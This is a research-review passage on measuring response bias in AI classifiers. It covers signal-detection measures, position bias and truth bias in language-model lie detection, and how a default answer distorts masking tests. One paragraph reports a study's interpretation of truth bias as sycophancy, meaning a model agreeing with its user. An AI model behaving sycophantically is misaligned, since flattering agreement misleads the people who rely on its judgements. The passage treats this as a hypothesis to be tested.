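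Researchers disagree about whether models favour an option's position or its letter. *GYROval* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the letter matters more. In the Ukrainian questions, however, Sonnet still avoided the first position when Cyrillic letters or digits replaced the Latin letters, choosing it in 9% to 10% of answers with every type of label. Reordering the options while keeping the labels in place controls for both causes.

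### What each measure requires

The choice of measure often depends on what data is available. Windisch, for example, could not analyse the probabilities behind the models' answers because they were not consistently available for the three commercial models.

| Measure | Needs the true outcomes | Needs probabilities | Works with more than two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ and c from the two rates | Yes | No | No |
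| d′ from the AUC | Yes | Yes, or confidence ratings | No |
| Calibration with "N/A" or random words | No | Yes | Yes |
| BiasScore | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RSD | Yes | No | Yes |
| Share of "yes" across reversed questions | No | No | No |
| Share of answers at each position, in random order | No | No | Yes |

If only the final answers are visible, d′ and c can still be calculated, but they assume two equally wide bell curves. If the curves differ in width, moving the threshold also changes the calculated d′, so a pure leaning can look like a difference in ability. Both numbers also become unstable when a model is nearly always right, because z changes quickly near 0 and 1. In 200 cases, one fewer false alarm can lower the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.5%, which moves z from −2.33 to −2.58.

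With three classes, as in the employment tribunal study, one can calculate d′ and c for each class against the other two. The three values of c are hard to interpret separately, because a model that leans toward "loss" must give at least one other answer less often. RSD summarises all the classes in one number but doesn't show which one the model favours. To find out, one has to use the confusion matrix to compare how often the model gives each answer with how often that answer is correct.

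## What a leaning toward one answer means

Suppose half of the statements in a test are lies, and a model calls 90% of all the statements truthful. The measures in the previous section show how large this leaning is, but not what causes it. A leaning can be a mistake or good judgement. Lie detection is a useful case because people also lean toward one answer when they judge whether someone is lying, and because researchers can choose the proportion of lies in a test.

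### Possible causes and how to test them

Giving the same answer every time can be the best strategy. Suppose a judge believes that 70% of statements are honest, and the evidence in any one statement can at most double or halve the odds. The odds of honesty start at 7 to 3. The most suspicious statement lowers them to 7 to 6, a 54% chance of honesty, so "truthful" is always more likely to be correct. A model that never answers "deceptive" may therefore be combining only a moderate starting probability of honesty with weak evidence.

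Treating one kind of error as worse than the other can have the same effect. If accusing an honest person is four times as bad as missing a lie, a judge should answer "deceptive" only when the probability of a lie is above 4 / (4 + 1) = 80%. Such a judge will rarely accuse anyone, even if lies and truths are equally common.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A sensible prior when evidence is thin | Add strong evidence, such as a clear contradiction | The leaning shrinks |
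| A wrong belief about how common lies are | State the true proportion in the prompt | The answers move toward that proportion |
| A preference for a label's wording or position | Rename or reorder the answers | The leaning follows the word or the position |
| An effect of the prompt | Reword the request but keep the task | The leaning changes with the wording |
| A habit from training | Compare the same model before and after a stage of training | The leaning appears or grows at that stage |
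| Unequal costs of the two errors | Ask for a probability instead of a verdict | The probabilities lean less than the verdicts |

More than one of these can be true. For example, training may have given a model its belief about how common lies are, or a reluctance to accuse people.

### Truth bias in people and models

People can tell truths from lies only about 54% of the time, according to research summarised in *A Survey on the Criteria Used to Judge (Fake) News*. They also tend to believe others, honest or not, which psychologists call *truth bias*. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* explains that this bias affects which errors people make but doesn't improve their overall accuracy.

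Truth-default theory explains the bias as a reasonable assumption, since most people are honest most of the time. Reluctance to accuse others may also contribute. *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) attributes this reluctance to the harmful social consequences of false accusations. People made accusations more often when a lie-detection algorithm was available. Perhaps they felt less responsible for an accusation that the algorithm supported, but they may also have trusted its predictions.

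Instructions can also shift people's answers. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues showed people videos about what generative AI can produce, including political disinformation. The videos made people more likely to call online news false, but no better at telling true stories from false ones.

Markowitz and Hancock (2024), in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, compared people with early chatbots on nearly 1,000 judgements. People judged 59% to 64% of messages truthful. The chatbots judged 67% truthful when told that half of the messages were deceptive, and 97% and 99% with the other two prompts. A wrong belief about the proportion of lies could therefore explain much of the chatbots' leaning toward "truthful".

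Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, used the same three kinds of prompt with newer models. The models judged 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake. For six of the models, the table shows the percentage of reviews each judged truthful.

| Model | Neutral question | Prompt says the text might be deceptive | Prompt says half are deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.5 | 93.0 | 85.0 |
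| DeepSeek R1 | 92.5 | 69.0 | 74.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79.5 | 65.5 | 55.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.5 | 29.0 | 39.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 60.0 | 53.5 | 52.5 |
| o3 | 57.5 | 49.5 | 56.5 |

The models seem to lean for different reasons. GPT-4.1 classified 85% of the reviews as truthful even when the prompt gave the correct proportion, so a wrong estimate of that proportion can't be the main cause unless the model didn't use that figure. Mentioning possible deception in the prompt reversed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's leaning and lowered its accuracy from 69.5% to 59.5%. The same change raised R1's accuracy from 52.5% to 61%.

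The third prompt also asked for a one-word answer, so it doesn't isolate the effect of beliefs about the proportion of lies. A better comparison would use prompts that differ only in the stated proportion.

Barkett and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning reduces truth bias. On average, the three reasoning models in the table (R1, Sonnet and o3) judged 59% of the reviews truthful, compared with 71% for the other three. But with every prompt, R1 leaned toward "truthful" more than V3 did. These two are the easiest pair to compare because DeepSeek trained both from the same base model. Haiku and Sonnet, for instance, differ in size as well as in reasoning.

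They also interpret a strong leaning toward "truthful" as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user, but the user in these prompts expressed no opinion about the reviews. Having the user say that a review looks fake would test this explanation. A sycophantic model should then answer "deceptive" more often.

### Arguments that the writer did not believe

Fake reviews can differ from real ones in ways that have little to do with lying, such as who wrote them. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, tried to separate lying from such differences. They count an argument as deceptive if its writer doesn't believe it, whether or not it is true. For example, if someone who thinks camels store water in their humps argues that the humps store fat, their argument is deceptive even though it is correct.

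In the first German collection, participants argued for a statement the researchers had assigned and then reported whether they believed it. Of the 1,031 arguments, 62% were deceptive. In two later collections, with 968 German and 804 English arguments, each participant defended a statement they strongly believed and also its opposite, so exactly half of the arguments were deceptive.

Four models first judged the texts using a simple prompt stating that the writer's intention mattered more than factual accuracy. On 654 of the English arguments, Mistral 7B answered "truthful" about 79% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 88%, Llama 8B 93% and Qwen 14B 99%. Each was right 50% to 52% of the time.

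The researchers then tried a longer prompt that listed possible signs of deception, and a version that also told the model to reason step by step. They tested both prompts on 150 other English arguments and included two larger models. The percentages of "deceptive" answers below are calculated from the published accuracy on each class.

| Model | "Deceptive" answers, no reasoning first | "Deceptive" answers, step by step | Accuracy, no reasoning first | Accuracy, step by step |
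|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 12% | 88% | 48% | 47% |
| Llama 8B | 17% | 56% | 52% | 51% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% | 42% | 47% | 49% |
| Llama 70B | 10% | 16% | 52% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 13% | 51% | 55% |

Step-by-step reasoning completely reversed Mistral's leaning but hardly changed its accuracy. Velutharambath and colleagues describe a leaning toward "deceptive" in the smaller models, but on these texts GPT-4o-mini's answers only became more balanced. The two larger models leaned toward "truthful" with both prompts. With 150 texts, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, so every accuracy in the table is consistent with guessing.

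The step-by-step prompt began with an instruction to analyse the text for "deception cues". Writing out a list of suspicious features may make models more likely to answer "deceptive". The other prompt also listed such features but did not have this effect, so the list alone is not enough to cause the shift. Asking a model to begin with signs of honesty would show whether reasoning in general causes the shift or only reasoning about deception.

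The answer format could also contribute to a model's leaning. Models had to fill in a field called "is_lying" with "true" or "false", so a preference for the word "false" would look like truth bias. This can't fully explain Mistral's behaviour, because its leaning reversed while the field stayed the same. It could still explain the larger models' leaning, and renaming the field "is_honest" would test this.

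Mistral often cited an honest tone or accurate facts to explain its wrong answers. In four examples about camels, it labeled every argument truthful, including two containing the false claim that the humps store water. In one of those two cases, it described the claim as accurate.

### Whether the text contains any signal

Velutharambath and colleagues doubt that anyone can detect such lies from the text alone. None of the linguistic features they tested, such as pronouns, negative words and text length, correlated significantly with deception in any of their three collections. On new topics, classifiers trained on the collections did about as well as guessing. If the texts contain no signs of deception, a better prompt can't improve detection, and researchers can measure only the model's leaning toward one answer.

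Some other datasets clearly contain a signal, including one of honest and dishonest opinions on issues such as abortion. On most of these texts, Mistral recognised 59% of the lies and 93% of the truths with the simple prompt, compared with 23% and 81% for the English arguments. These rates give a d′ of 1.70 for the opinions and only 0.14 for the arguments. Mistral leaned toward "truthful" on both (c = 0.62 and 0.81), so a lack of evidence is not the only reason for its leaning.

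Velutharambath and colleagues suspect that models succeed on older datasets by picking up traces of how researchers collected them. They have some support, since the features that correlate with lying vary between datasets. On the other side, *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which 3,653 trained models averaged 74.4% accuracy. High accuracy within a dataset could come from learning either real signs of lying or traces of the collection method. Training on one dataset and testing on another would help separate these explanations.

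The new collections also have features that could hide a real signal. The researchers asked participants to be convincing in both conditions, and participants had little at stake. Velutharambath and colleagues acknowledge that lies with serious consequences may be easier to detect.

Checking the facts might also help a model in the two later collections. If most participants chose to defend a true statement as their own belief, most of the deceptive arguments would defend false statements. A model could then beat chance by calling false claims deceptive, but the prompts discouraged this.

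### The opposite leaning

A model can also lean toward different answers in different situations. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) tested whether Gemini 1.5 Flash could tell if people in recordings were lying. When people described their feelings about friends, the model labelled 71.7% of them truthful and was right 57.7% of the time. When an interviewer questioned people about cheating, it labelled more than three quarters of them as lying. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025) reports that in one experiment the model correctly identified 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths.

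A fixed preference for the word "truthful" can't explain both results, but an expectation that depends on the situation could, since a person accused of cheating has more reason to lie than a person talking about a friend. This expectation was far too strong, however. On interviews that people judge correctly more than 70% of the time, the model's accuracy dropped to 15.9% when the proportion of liars was realistic. A model that leans toward "lying" can score this low only if most of the interviewees are honest, in which case always answering "truthful" would have been much more accurate.

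According to the study's preprint, the model performed below chance on these interviews. If lies and truths were equally common in that comparison, a leaning alone can't explain the result, and the model may also have mistaken signs of honesty for signs of lying.

### Masking reveals the default answer

A leaning toward one answer also affects masking tests, because a model has to fall back on a default answer when masking removes the evidence. Its accuracy then depends on how common that answer is in the test set. If nothing useful remains in the text, accuracy can be calculated as for a position habit, by multiplying the share of cases in which the model gives each answer by the share in which that answer is right, and adding the results.

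Suppose a model reads full debate transcripts and correctly predicts the winner in 75% of the debates won by the side for the motion and 65% of those won by the side against it. Researchers then mask so much of the text that no evidence is left. The table shows what happens with two possible defaults.

| Input and default answer | Accuracy when 70% of debates are won by "for" | Accuracy when 50% are |
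|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 72% | 70% |
| Masked, always answers "for" | 70% | 50% |
| Masked, always answers "against" | 30% | 50% |

If the model defaults to "for", it loses only two points on the first test set and seems robust to masking. On the balanced set, it loses 20 points and is no better than chance. If it defaults to "against", it loses 42 points on the first set. Masking removes all the model's evidence in every case, so the losses differ only because of how well the default fits the test set.

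A paired test can miss this too. In a set of 200 debates where the side for the motion won 140, a model that switched to answering "for" every time would correct 35 wrong answers and make 39 right ones wrong. McNemar's test would find no significant difference, although the model changed 37% of its answers. Accuracy on each class would reveal the problem, because it would be 100% for one class and 0% for the other.

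Velutharambath and colleagues' German data contain a real example of the same effect, without masking. With the simple prompt, Mistral correctly labelled 6% of the lies and 97% of the truths when tested on most of the first collection, and 8% and 95% on most of the second. It behaved almost identically on both, but its overall accuracy was 39% on the first and 51% on the second because 64% of the texts in the first set were lies.

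Step-by-step reasoning then seemed to help on one collection and not on the other, but in both cases Mistral had switched to calling nearly every text deceptive. Its accuracy rose from 47% to 58% on separate test texts from the first collection, where lies were still the majority, and fell from 52% to 49% on the second.

A leaning can also stay hidden until the model has little evidence to go on. Reif and Schwartz point out that a model may be equally accurate on every class while its average probabilities favour one of them, and that this could cause unequal accuracy on harder cases. In their experiments, further training on 16 labelled examples made accuracy more even across classes but average probabilities less even. Because masking makes cases harder, a model that seems corrected on full texts may still favour one answer when texts are masked.

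Partial masking usually leaves some evidence, so the default affects only some of the answers. For example, Suchecki and Florès's simulated survey respondents gave more uniform answers after masking, but not identical ones. To estimate the default, researchers can mask the whole text and count how often the model gives each answer. From these counts, they can calculate the accuracy that the default alone would produce on their test set. The more the model exceeds this accuracy on partly masked texts, the more usable evidence those texts contain, assuming the default stays the same when only part of the text is missing.

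Paraphrasing may change the leaning instead of exposing it. Pfründer and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 to rewrite statements so that a trained lie detector would misjudge them. It succeeded with 90.6% of the lies but only 4.2% of the truths. Researchers who use a language model to remove a cue by paraphrasing should therefore check whether the paraphrasing pushes all texts toward the same class.

### Whether to correct a leaning

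Removing a model's leaning toward one answer can make its forecasts worse. Suppose 90% of the questions in a forecasting contest resolve "no", and a model has no evidence about any of them. Its best forecast for "yes" is 10% on each question. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (0 or 1), and lower is better. The model's score would be 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. Calibrating the model until it gives both answers 50% would raise the score to 0.25.

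The prior still matters when there is evidence. If a news report triples the odds of "yes", a model that starts from 10% should move to 25%, while a model that starts from 50% would move to 75% and confidently predict "yes" far too often.

The case for correcting a leaning is strongest when the leaning doesn't match the situation where people will use the model. Gemini's leaning toward "lying" would get most honest interviewees accused. A preference for the word "false" or for the first option is unrelated to the outcome, so it can improve accuracy only by luck. Correction also makes models or prompts easier to compare, as Mistral's results on the first German collection show.

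A leaning that matches the test set may still be wrong elsewhere. In that collection, 62% of the arguments were lies because of how the researchers chose and assigned the statements. A model that learned to expect that rate would score better on similar test texts, but would learn nothing about how often people lie in ordinary life.

Balancing the test set avoids rewarding such a leaning, but a balanced test measures how well a model separates two equally common classes, and users usually want to know how often a particular answer will be right. Suppose a lie detector flags 80% of lies and 20% of honest statements. On a balanced test, 80% of the statements it flags are lies. Among 1,000 statements that include 50 lies, it would flag 40 lies and 190 honest statements, so only 17% of the flagged statements would be lies.

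Researchers can serve both purposes by reporting accuracy for each class, which doesn't depend on how common the classes are, and then calculating the results for the proportions expected in real use. They can also adjust a model's probabilities to those proportions. If the probabilities reflect a 50% rate of lies but the true rate is 10%, dividing the model's odds of a lie by nine corrects the difference. For a classifier trained on labelled examples, the rate reflected in its probabilities is usually close to the rate in the training data. For a prompted language model, nobody knows this rate in advance, and it may change with the wording of the prompt, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers about hotel reviews suggest.
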